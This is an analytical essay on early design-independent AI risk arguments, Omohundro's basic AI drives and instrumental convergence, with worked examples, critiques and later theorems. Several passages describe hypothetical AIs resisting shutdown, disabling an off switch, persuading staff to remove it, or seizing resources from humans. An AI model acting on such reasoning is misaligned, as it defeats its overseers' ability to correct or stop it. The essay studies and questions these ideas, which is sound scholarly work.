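# Early AI risk arguments that named no design: how much credit their generality deserved

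## The early arguments and the dispute over what they left out

In the 2000s a few writers warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would be dangerous, using design-independent arguments, which don't depend on how an AI system is built. The best known of these writers are Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford; and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist. Roughly, they argued that any system that pursues goals well will have reasons to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with nearly every goal. This could harm people even if the goal itself looked harmless. They meant the argument to apply to neural networks, theorem provers, and machines nobody had thought of yet. People have disputed ever since whether that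 breadth counts for or against the argument.

### Optimization, goals and utility

An optimization process searches among possibilities for those that score high on some measure. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, observed that only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange the atoms in a Toyota Corolla would make a working vehicle of any sort, so designing a Corolla means hitting a very small target. The blog post measures optimization in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of all possible outcomes divided by the number at least as good as the one reached. A process that can reach the best millionth of the possibilities exerts about 20 bits, since 2 to the 20th power is a little over a million. The definition does not require a mind, so Yudkowsky counted natural selection as an optimization process, though a stupid one by human standards because it uses so much time and material.

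A goal-directed system picks actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. For example, a friend driving you to the airport turns left at a junction because she expects the turn to bring the car closer to the terminal, and if the road is closed, she finds another. Yudkowsky (2006) used this example in a draft book chapter to argue that a passenger who does not know the city cannot predict any single turn but can confidently predict where the car will end up.

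A thermostat looks similar but is a much weaker case. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, called it the classic example of goal-oriented behavior because it steers a room towards 73 degrees by turning on the air conditioning at 74 and the heating at 72. But a thermostat cannot predict the future, so it does nothing about a person walking across the room to take it off the wall. The warnings of the 2000s concern systems more like the driver, because they can foresee what would happen to their goals if somebody switched them off.

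A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an observer can describe an agent as choosing whatever has the highest expected number. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella might value staying dry with free hands at 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella at 8, and getting soaked at 0. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so the person takes it. If the chance is 10%, the expected value of leaving it rises to 9, so the person leaves it at home. Few people actually do this calculation, but the concept only requires that they behave as if they did.

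Some patterns of choice fit no utility function. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. No set of numbers can represent those preferences, and someone with them could drive in circles indefinitely, using up time and energy without ending up better off.

### The texts of 2001 to 2008

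The earliest of the main texts is *Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length work that the Singularity Institute published on 15 June 2001. Most of it concerns how to give an AI benevolent goals that survive while the AI rewrites its own program. In it, Yudkowsky asserted that any real-world AI will use goal-oriented cognition, meaning that it will compare the world with a desired state and choose actions that close the gap. He also described a scenario a skeptic might raise, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, converts the solar system into computing material and exterminates humanity in the process. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) updated the part of the theory about what a friendly AI should aim at.

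Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example that most people now associate with AI risk. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake and creates a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom defined a superintelligence purely by what it can do, as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He said that it might run on a single computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

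Yudkowsky drafted *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* in 2006, and Oxford University Press published it two years later in a volume on global catastrophic risks (Yudkowsky, 2008). He treated AI as one region in a huge space of possible optimization processes, and wrote in the draft that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He spent much of the chapter warning against assuming that a powerful AI would share human motives, or would be kind without anyone having worked out how to make it so. He said he could find no major earlier works on the topic to cite.

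Omohundro (2008) made the boldest claim to generality in the same year, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the breadth of human ability. *The basic AI drives* argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have a number of drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. Omohundro derived them from the pressure on a self-improving system to become a rational economic agent. He gave the example of a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers took great care, he said, it would resist attempts to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources in order to play more chess.

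The word "drive" misleads some readers, who imagine an urge. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals because these are useful to all of them. He compared this to filling out tax returns, which many people with different aims do to avoid trouble, though nobody has a drive to do it.

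The texts leave out less than the label "design-independent" suggests, since all of them include claims about goals. In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed a detailed goal architecture. Bostrom held that a superintelligence would rationally keep its top goal if it had a definite goal structure with one goal clearly at the top, and he doubted that humans have such a structure. Omohundro began by defining an intelligent system as one trying to accomplish some goal, then told an audience of AI researchers that he did not care whether it ran on neural nets, production systems (large collections of if-then rules), theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He expected learning and self-improvement to push nearly all such systems towards the same architecture eventually, whatever their initial design.

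The early arguments lack a mechanism, meaning an account of the parts and steps by which a particular kind of machine would come to form a plan for, say, avoiding shutdown. Omohundro describes a robot whose goal is to play more chess, but he doesn't specify its program, its training procedure or how much computing power it has.

### What AI could do in about 2008

No machine of the time came close to fitting these descriptions. AI programs did useful work in narrow fields, and *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) listed trading systems, video games, battlebots and fraud detection as typical uses. The chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion in 1997, but Bostrom pointed out that it was smart only at chess and, even there, not vastly better than the best humans. Yudkowsky described theorem provers that could check the design of a computer chip with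 155 million transistors, provided that a human engineer guided them through the intermediate steps. Machine vision and hearing mostly did not work. According to *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides by the Cornell computer scientist Selman, machine perception only started to work in the five or so years after 2009.

No one knew, either, which method would lead from such programs to general intelligence. The best evidence on what specialists believed comes from a survey of 21 people at the second AGI conference, in 2009. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) reported in *How long until human-level AI?* that the respondents disagreed strongly about the timing and order of key milestones. According to AI Impacts' summary, *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that an AI would pass the Turing test (passing for a human in conversation) by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90%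 chance by 2075. A strong majority thought that "integrative" designs, which combine several techniques, were more likely to succeed than any single technique, but this left open which techniques to combine. The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference on general AI, so they were probably more hopeful than the field at large.

AI researchers in general were not worried. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society in the United States, convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. Its interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), appeared the following August. Overall the panel was skeptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself faster and faster, and of any large-scale loss of control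 over intelligent systems. Selman, who co-chaired the panel, later recalled that the warnings came from outside AI and struck the researchers as too alarmist.

Anyone writing about the risks of advanced AI in those years therefore had to either guess at a design or argue without one. Guessing would probably have gone badly. Yudkowsky, for instance, compared the early faith in neural networks trained by backpropagation to alchemy. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks trained by this method, which adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. If he had based his case on a particular design, it seems unlikely that he would have picked that one.

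The second reason came from engineering. A bridge designer assumes heavier traffic than anyone forecasts, because a bridge that can carry tanks can also carry minivans. Yudkowsky wanted safety work to follow the same principle, so he asked what would keep an AI friendly if it improved itself within hours, understood its own goal system completely and could hide its thoughts from its programmers. This is a sensible way to plan for the worst, but it is not evidence that the worst will happen, and a reader can easily mistake the planning assumption for a prediction. Yudkowsky separately held that a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome.

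### The two verdicts

People who find the arguments persuasive tend to see the missing design as a strength, because a forecast that rests on a guess about future technology fails if the guess is wrong. A 2008 argument that derived the danger from the inner workings of theorem provers would have stopped applying once the field moved on to other methods, whereas an argument based on the pursuit of goals still applies as long as the new machines also pursue goals. People rightly reason this way in some ordinary cases. A passenger being driven to the airport can predict where the car will end up without knowing the route. Someone playing Deep Blue can predict losing without predicting a single move, and would be foolish to wait for an explanation of the program first.

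The critics reply that we trust those predictions because of a long record. Passengers have watched friends drive to airports many times, and Deep Blue had played a lot of chess, but nobody in 2008 had observed a superintelligence. An argument that names no machine also gives an engineer no component to examine and no experiment to run. If a system turns out to be docile, the argument's defenders can always say that it was not advanced enough, or that its designers had counteracted the drive. The economist Robin Hanson made a related complaint, that general concepts need testing on familiar cases first, in his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, later published in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

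Those who were worried about AI conceded much of this. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to put them in mathematical form. Yudkowsky admitted that there were no actuarial statistics on AI risk and no precise, well-confirmed model for calculating it, which he thought made the danger more worrying. He also told his readers to resist making claims about all possible minds. He mocked the alchemists for having no exact causal mechanism for turning lead into gold, though his critics were asking him for much the same kind of explanation.

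To choose between these verdicts, a careful observer in 2008 would have had to write the argument out and see which machines it covers. The observer would also have had to decide whether leaving out the design strengthens the argument, check whether machines that people can build meet its assumptions, and work out what it rules out. The next steps would have been to compare it with predictions that pests and microbes will become resistant, and with other warnings that came before anyone knew the mechanism, and then to put a probability on it. Experiments on trained models now make it possible to check that probability.

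## Write out the argument and say which machines it covers

Omohundro set out the fullest version of the argument in two papers and two talks between September 2007 and March 2008. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he derived four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The basic AI drives* followed within months and covered the protection of a system's goals at greater length. The combined argument has eight steps.

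1. An AI system picks actions because it expects them to achieve some goal. (Assumption)
2. Some changes to its own program or hardware would help it achieve that goal for the rest of its existence, so it has a reason to make them. (Incentive)
3. An agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. (Mathematics)
4. A self-improving system will find and remove such weaknesses, and so will come to behave roughly as if it maximized expected utility. (Prediction)
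5. If its utility function changed, its future actions would serve something else, so it has a reason to prevent this. (Incentive)
6. If somebody switches it off, it can do nothing more for its goal, so it has a reason to stay on. (Incentive)
7. More space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, so it has a reason to acquire them. (Incentive)
8. It will act on these reasons unless somebody has explicitly counteracted them. (Prediction)

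If an action would serve a machine's goal, the machine has an incentive to take it. To predict that the machine will take it, we must also show that it will notice the opportunity, be able to act on it, and have no stronger reason not to.

### Money lost in a circle

The mathematical step comes from work that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern began in the 1940s. Its simplest case is a circular preference like the one for Memphis, New York and Chicago. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) uses a version with three Californian cities. Suppose someone holds a voucher for a weekend in Palo Alto. They would pay $1 to swap it for a weekend in San Francisco, $1 to swap San Francisco for Berkeley, and $1 to swap Berkeley for Palo Alto. A travel agent who offers all three swaps collects $3 and hands back the original voucher. A customer who starts with $100 has $97 after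 one round and $1 after 33 rounds, even though they preferred the new voucher in every swap.

No utility function over the cities fits these choices, because Palo Alto's number would have to be higher than itself. The full theorem also covers bets. If someone's odds are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that they will accept but that will lose them money wherever the roulette ball lands.

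Von Neumann and his successors started from axioms that they thought a rational agent would accept. Omohundro conceded that an AI that had evolved in some complicated way might not obey them, so he argued instead from the losses an agent could suffer by violating them. This is an improvement, but a loss that is possible in theory may never occur. Omohundro described a bird that attacked its reflection in his family's car bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this weakness, he said, because it removes only those that harm an animal in its surroundings. He expected a self-improving AI to do better, by considering every situation in which it might lose and repairing itself in advance. That is a prediction about a kind of machine that nobody had built, and the theorem does not imply it.

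Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, gave several reasons why a system might not rewrite its goals as a utility function. No real machine has the resources to calculate the expected utility of every action. A system that understands itself poorly might also avoid the rewrite because it could permanently lose something it valued. People get by with inconsistent preferences, since they may buy an extended warranty they don't need but seldom fall for the same blatant trick repeatedly. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the case for instrumental convergence, but he too doubts that the threat of sure losses would turn every highly optimized agent into a utility maximizer.

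The step can also be true but useless. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that any sequence of decisions maximizes some utility function if the function can be as complicated as you like. The customer with the vouchers is consistent if they enjoy swapping vouchers. To predict anything from the statement that a system maximizes utility, we need to know roughly what its utility function covers.

Much of the argument's generality depends on this step. If self-improvement does not push systems of every kind towards rational economic behaviour, the later steps cover only machines that already plan ahead to achieve a goal, a much smaller class than all AI systems.

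### A harmless task and an off switch

The case for self-protection needs less theory. Omohundro (2016) stated it in one sentence about a chess robot in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, and reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends.

Suppose an AI has the job of cataloguing a library and gets 100 points if it finishes. There is a 10% chance that the staff will switch it off first, in which case it gets nothing, so its expected score is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If it can give up 2 points to make sure nobody switches it off, it gets 98 for certain, so disabling the switch raises its expected score by 8 points. The calculation would be the same for playing chess or curing a disease, which is why the argument doesn't depend on the particular goal.

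Small changes to the numbers remove the incentive. If the chance of a switch-off is only 1%, the AI can expect 99 points by doing nothing, so the precaution isn't worth 2 points. Or suppose there is a 15% risk that the staff catch the AI tampering and shut it down for good. Tampering then has an expected score of 0.85 × 98 = 83.3, and the AI does better by leaving the switch alone. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) made a similar point about conflict on a larger scale. An AI that could plausibly threaten humanity, but couldn't be confident of winning, has less chance of winning than a very powerful one and also less motive to fight rather than cooperate.

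The librarian AI also has only one thing it cares about. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- They are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

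Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The library calculation supports the claim about usefulness, but it supports a claim about behaviour only for an agent that values nothing the tampering would damage.

Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a modest goal might not limit how many resources an AI would use. An AI whose goal was to make 32 paperclips, for example, could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had really made 32. This argument assumes that the AI has no reason to avoid the extra checks. If it cared even slightly about saving electricity, it would stop once another check was worth less to it than the electricity required.

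### Four readings of "any design"

Omohundro's claim that the drives will appear in advanced AI systems "of any design" could mean at least four things:

- Every possible AI system that is advanced enough will have them.
- Most possible systems will have them.
- Most of the systems that people would actually build will have them.
- A system will have them by default, unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

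Omohundro described the scope of his argument differently at different times. He told the 2007 audience that his discussion applied to all AIs. In Memphis the following March, he said it applied to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", including all those discussed at the conference. His 2013 article, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, starts from the observation that most goals require physical and computational resources, and keeps the exception for drives that are explicitly contradicted.

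One counterexample refutes the claim about every possible system, and there are several. The LessWrong Wiki entry *Basic AI drives* describes an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and another that destroys itself so that a more capable AI with the same goals can take over. Omohundro listed his own exceptions to goal protection, though he regarded them as odd. For example, a system might add a taste for revenge to its utility function and show the change to a rival as a deterrent. Southan, Ward and Semler argued in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

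In a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky gave a general reason to expect counterexamples. He asked readers to consider only the minds specifiable in a trillion bits or less. A claim about all of them has 2 to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that at least one has some property has as many chances to be true. He concluded that people should resist saying that all minds do something or that none do, and should instead explain what a mind does by its particular makeup. *Mind design space is wide*, a later reference article on Arbital, similarly suggests that the answer to most questions about AI may be "it depends on the exact mind design".

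Taken literally, this advice counts against any design-independent argument, including Yudkowsky's own. But a claim about every possible mind can still hold, however many there are, if there is a proof of it. No mind can find the largest prime number, for instance, because there isn't one. Omohundro had a theorem for only one of his steps, so his argument could not support a claim about every mind.

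The claim about most possible systems requires some way of counting them. Suppose that switching an AI off leads to outcome A, while staying on lets it choose between B and C. Its goals could rank the three outcomes in six orders. A comes first in two of them, so if all six are equally likely, the AI has a reason to stay on in four cases out of six. This is the intuition behind much of the argument, since an agent that stays on usually has more outcomes to choose from. But the figure depends on how we describe the situation. If the AI can also choose between two ways of handing over its work before it goes off, each side has two outcomes and the chance that it has a reason to stay on falls to a half.

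Tarsney developed a general version of this idea. It concerns an agent that maximizes expected utility and gets its goals from a random process that favours no outcome over any other. He concluded that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most final goals. He also proved that the claim often predicts nothing, because without information about an agent's goals there is no way to rank all its options by how much power they give. The claim is more informative about agents that have a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

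Engineers, however, don't pick goals at random. They try to make products that work, and they discard many that don't. The systems they build might be safer or more dangerous than a typical possible mind, and counting possible minds can't show which. The claim about systems people would build therefore needs evidence about real programs and designers, including whether the systems have the kind of preferences the argument assumes.

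*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects to Omohundro's own example of a chess-playing machine. It argues that programmers define a chess program's goal over the game of chess, so the goal means nothing outside the game. The program can only choose among legal moves, and stopping someone from unplugging it isn't one of them, however much computing power it has. The post accepts that a chess player with a wider range of actions would be different. If someone taught chess to a military drone that could identify and kill people, it wouldn't be surprising if the drone killed its opponent. This is a good objection to applying the argument to ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro was imagining a robot that could act in the world and whose utility depended on how many games it won there.

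Humans also pose a problem for the claim that the drives are nearly universal. Armstrong and colleagues noted that many people turn down powerful careers and that some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. Anyone who makes the claim must therefore hold either that AIs will have different motives from much of humanity, or that these people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues thought this position might be true but found no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

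The claim about defaults is the easiest to defend, because the words "unless explicitly counteracted" exclude many of the cases that would refute it. In the library example, suppose the designers take away 10 points if the AI tampers with its switch. Tampering is now worth 88 points and leaving the switch alone is still worth 90, so the AI leaves it alone. This is consistent with Omohundro's claim, because the designers have counteracted the drive. But the claim therefore predicts only what will happen when designers do nothing effective about the problem. We can't use it to work out how often that will be, and the exception makes it harder to test.

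The weaker claim would still be alarming if counteracting the drives were very difficult. Omohundro thought it was, at least for self-improvement. He said that a system given a revulsion against changing its own code would treat the revulsion as a problem to solve, and might build another agent to make the changes. The library AI might similarly avoid the penalty by persuading a member of staff to remove the switch. But in 2007 he had also said that agents need not follow a drive if their top-level goals contradict it, though this has an economic cost. The eight steps don't establish whether designers can write or train in goals that do this reliably. Tarsney treats the difficulty of removing such tendencies before deployment as a further premise in the case for catastrophic risk, and says it is unclear whether that premise will turn out to be true.

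### What the later theorems prove

In 2016 Benson-Tilsen and Soares examined the claim about resources in a model universe made up of separate regions. An agent starts with some resources and chooses what to do in each region. Its actions can use up resources or produce more. Each region's final state has a value, and the agent picks the strategy with the highest total value.

Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, perhaps the one where humans live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that if it can take resources there without any permanent loss, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every best strategy includes taking some. The result still holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

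They illustrated this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Suppose the humans' region contains 1010, the agent's region contains 0000, and the agent gets a point for each 1 in its own region only. If it leaves the humans alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to flip the other two, and scores 2. If it burns all four of the humans' bits, it can flip all four of its own and score 4. An agent that also got points for 1s in the humans' region would still change that region, burning the 0s or turning them into 1s, with at most one 0 left over. Humans who liked the pattern 1010 would therefore lose it in both cases.

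Waser, a critic of Omohundro's, argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend to become ethical, because cooperation and trade are also useful for most goals. The agent in the model does trade, but only while trade brings in more than force would. Waser's conclusion is therefore reasonable for machines that are not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

These proofs rest on strong assumptions. The agent always finds the best strategy, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged more or less requires it to be omniscient. The regions are independent except for the resources that pass between them, and their values add up. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its death only crudely, by having its actions stop working. The theorems therefore support the step about acquiring resources much better than the step about self-protection. Benson-Tilsen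 and Soares also conceded that the results may have little bearing on what a program with limited computing power would do. The theorems also don't address whether a system that starts without a utility function will acquire one, since the model gives the agent one from the start.

### From "could" to "will"

Armstrong and colleagues split Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of generic design could end up with the drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They judged the weak claim nearly certain but said the strong claim needs extra assumptions, for instance that AIs will have fairly simple utility functions and will be willing to sacrifice anything else to them.

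People go wrong when they prove the weak claim and then rely on the strong one. Thorstad finds this mistake in Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence. Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things are useful for many goals to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them, and connects the two only with the word "implying". Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly prove theorems about the best strategies of a perfect maximizer, and for most of the paper they are careful about what this shows. But they end by calling it clear that "powerful AI systems" will not avert these incentives by default, although many powerful systems might not be maximizers.

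Critics can make the opposite mistake. An AI that prefers to use few resources refutes the claim about every possible system, but it is no evidence against the claim about defaults, because Omohundro allowed for exceptions like its unusual goal.

The derivation supports a conditional claim. If a system plans ahead, has goals that depend on what happens in the world, and can easily stop people from switching it off, it has a reason to stop them unless something else it values outweighs the gain. This covers the librarian AI whether it runs on a neural network or a theorem prover. It leaves out Deep Blue, which could only choose chess moves, and the thermostat, which could not plan.

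## Decide whether leaving out the design makes the argument stronger

The conditional claim about planning systems applies to neural networks and theorem provers alike. Some of the most secure results in science are general in this way, such as the limit on heat engines that the French engineer Sadi Carnot described in 1824. Supporters of the AI argument can reasonably ask why theirs should be treated differently.

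### A limit on every engine

A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work, and releases the rest into something cold. The largest share of the heat it can turn into work depends only on the two temperatures, counted from absolute zero. An engine that runs between a boiler at 500 kelvin and a river at 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/500 = 40% of the heat into work. That limit is the same whether engineers choose steam or helium, pistons or turbines.

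Suppose an inventor builds an engine that reaches 50% efficiency between temperatures where an ideal engine reaches 40%. It takes 100 joules from the boiler, does 50 joules of work and releases 50 joules into the river. That work can run an ideal engine backwards, as a refrigerator, which draws 75 joules out of the river and delivers 125 to the boiler. The boiler has then gained 25 joules and the river has lost 25, so heat has flowed from cold to hot with no outside help, which nobody has ever seen happen. The proof doesn't depend on how the inventor's engine is built, so no clever part can get around it. Carnot thought that heat was a fluid that engines pass along without using up, and physicists kept his limit after they dropped that theory.

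Carnot's limit is the best precedent for ignoring design, but it supports a different kind of claim from Omohundro's. He wanted to predict what AI systems will do. Carnot's limit is the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work, and it can't be used to predict how a particular engine will perform. If an engine converts only 5% of its heat, the explanation lies in its leaks and friction. It is also easy to tell which machines the limit covers. A fuel cell, for example, isn't a heat engine because it makes electricity directly from a chemical reaction. It is much harder to tell whether a program has goals that depend on what happens in the world.

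### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess is a closer comparison because it involves predicting behaviour. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would have guessed the same next move for both. He still expected Kasparov to win. This is a real prediction, since a draw or a loss would count against it. Astronomers forecast the positions of the planets by working forward step by step, but a chess spectator can forecast the result without predicting the moves that lead to it.

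Yudkowsky was careful to say that such a forecast requires some knowledge of the agent's goals and abilities. The spectator knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and has reason to think he is good at it. The passenger on the way to the airport has to know that the driver wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city. Chess ratings show that little else is necessary. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, whether the players are people or programs. But a rating is based on many past games, which make up for not knowing how the player thinks.

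A future superintelligence has no track record and nobody knows its goal, so the argument has to rely on what nearly every goal requires. Suppose a friend is on a long drive and you don't know where she is going. You can predict that she will stop for fuel. But stolen fuel would get her there just as well and more cheaply, so to rule out theft you have to rely on what you know about her, or about people in general. Similarly, the general argument gives a good reason to expect an AI to want resources, but much less basis for predicting what it would do to get them.

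### Bold claims that only decline a bet

Yudkowsky had another defence of general claims, which he called antiprediction. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (2008), he recalled a news story in which a reporter asked a man about his chances of winning a new Australian lottery. The man put them at fifty-fifty, since either he would win or he wouldn't. If a lottery draws six numbers from 45, there are 8,145,060 combinations and only one wins the jackpot. Telling the man that he will lose is only a refusal to bet on one combination in eight million, though it may sound like a confident forecast. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to aliens on television, who tend to have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand. You can predict that real aliens would look different without knowing anything about them.

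The AI argument can take this form too. Few of the goals a machine could have include the welfare of people, so someone who predicts that a superintelligence won't care about us is only predicting that its goals won't be among those few.

To call a range narrow, however, we need a way to measure it. A lottery has one, because the machine mixes the balls so that every combination is equally likely, but other subjects don't. Yudkowsky also applied antiprediction to how long an AI might take to go from below human ability to far above it. He noted that a week is about 10<sup>49</sup> Planck times, a unit physicists use for extremely short durations, and that nothing is special about the timescales on which humans live. He concluded that any AI that takes off at all will probably do so in less than a week or more than a century, though he called this a pretty naive version of the story. The probability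 of a takeoff in less than a week depends on the scale we use, and antiprediction gives us no basis for choosing one. It is about 80% if we spread our probability evenly over factors of ten, from one Planck time to the age of the universe, but about 0.002% if we spread it evenly over the years from zero to 1,000.

The argument from a narrow range also fails when somebody is aiming at that range, as AI developers will be. A working Toyota Corolla is a tiny target too, yet nobody predicts that the next one off the production line won't start. Yudkowsky could reply that car makers have had a century of practice, while in 2008 nobody knew how to specify a good goal for a powerful machine. That reply is strong, but it depends on the methods developers have for giving a system its goals, and those methods are part of the design.

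### Averaging over designs

To work out when silence about design is a strength, divide the ways of building an AI into design families, such as explicit goal-maximizers and programs that imitate people. The families must not overlap, and the list must include one for methods nobody has thought of. If F₁ to Fₙ are the families, the chance that the first very powerful AI will be dangerous is:

P(danger) = P(F₁) × P(danger | F₁) + P(F₂) × P(danger | F₂) + … + P(Fₙ) × P(danger | Fₙ)

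Here P(F₁) is the chance that the system will belong to family F₁, and P(danger | F₁) is the chance that it will be dangerous if it does.

An observer in 2008 could say very little about how likely each family of designs was to succeed. This doesn't matter if every family is likely to be dangerous. The families' chances of success add up to 1, so if each family has at least an 80% chance of being dangerous, the total chance of danger is at least 80%, however likely each family is to succeed. In that case, supporters are right to count silence about design as a strength. If a warning covers only theorem provers, we have to multiply its chance of danger by the chance that theorem provers will be the method that succeeds.

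People may give such general warnings too little credit. Yudkowsky quoted the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who noticed that lawyers don't tell juries that the defendant killed for money, or out of jealousy, or for revenge. Each added "or" makes the claim more probable but makes the lawyer sound less sure. A warning about neural networks or theorem provers or something not yet invented sounds unsure for the same reason.

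The total doesn't show whether the chance of danger differs between families of designs. A total of 50% could mean that every design has a 50% chance of being dangerous, or that half of the likely designs are almost certain to be dangerous and the rest are almost safe. Developers would gain nothing by switching designs in the first case, but in the second, switching could be the most useful thing they do, and an argument that leaves out design gives them no reason to consider it. Yudkowsky evidently believed that designs differ in this way, since he had spent much of 2001 describing a goal architecture that he hoped would stay friendly.

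### Where the weights come from

Someone who considers the families separately still has to decide how likely each one is. Hanson's *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans* (2008) criticizes one tempting way of doing this. It responds to Yudkowsky's claim that a self-improving AI would improve either very slowly or explosively fast. Hanson was writing about the speed of AI progress rather than Omohundro's drives, but his objection applies to both.

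Hanson imagined a company that asks investors for $1 million. Its analysts have studied many models of demand for the product, and nearly all fall into two classes. In the slow class the investors lose most of their money, and in the fast class they soon make billions. The company argues that the investment is excellent even if there is only a 0.1% chance that the fast class is right. A 0.1% chance of $3 billion, for example, is worth $3 million. But suppose that only one such venture in 100,000 has ever paid that much. At those odds, the chance of $3 billion is worth only $30,000, and the investors should not invest.

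Hanson argued that the number of models in a class is very weak evidence of how often the world behaves that way. Few million-dollar investments return billions, and few nations or species grow a thousandfold. He thought people were right to doubt forecasts of explosive growth, even if such forecasts "occupy half of an abstract model space". Likewise, someone who can describe ten possible AI designs, nine of them dangerous, hasn't shown that the chance of danger is 90%. The chance that a design gets built depends on whether it works, what it costs to build and whether anyone wants to buy it.

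Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AIs would not take off, but replied that Microsoft and Google did create enormous demand, so no universal law can prevent such growth. He also argued that many of the things that hold back human economies, such as poor incentives and regulation, would not plausibly apply to a single mind. Hanson answered that he wasn't denying that explosions ever happen, but that our ability to find models with an explosion in them is little evidence of whether one will happen.

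Hanson was right that estimating the probability of explosive growth requires knowing how often it happens. Microsoft shows that such growth is possible, but investors also need to know its frequency. His objection removes one reason to assign the danger a high probability, but it doesn't show that the probability is low. The frequencies he uses come from companies, nations and species, and none of these is much like a program that can rewrite itself.

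Hanson didn't object to leaving out detail as such, and said in the same debate that any model of minds must do so to be useful for forecasting world trends. Yudkowsky accepted that history often fails to settle which simplification is right. His example in *Underconstrained Abstractions* (2008) was Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The growth might depend on the passing of time, on rising investment, or on the efforts of researchers who think at human speed. All three accounts fit the past, but they lead to different forecasts once computers start doing the research. He told Hanson that anyone who criticizes other people's abstractions should criticize their own too.

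Yudkowsky's abstraction has this weakness too. In 2008 everything known about general-purpose planners came from humans and other animals. That evidence fits the claim that capable planners seek resources and protect themselves, but it fits equally well the claim that evolved creatures do so because their ancestors would otherwise have died without offspring. The two claims have different implications for a machine that plans but did not evolve.

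### What a missing mechanism costs

Biologists have argued for decades about what models give up to be general. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argued that nobody can maximize generality, realism and precision at once in a model of a complex system. Many fishery biologists give up generality to make exact forecasts for one species in one situation. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism, using general equations that ignore such things as time lags. Levins gave up precision, predicting, for instance, only the direction in which tropical species would differ from temperate ones. Omohundro made a similar choice when he predicted what tendencies AI systems would have but not how strong they would be.

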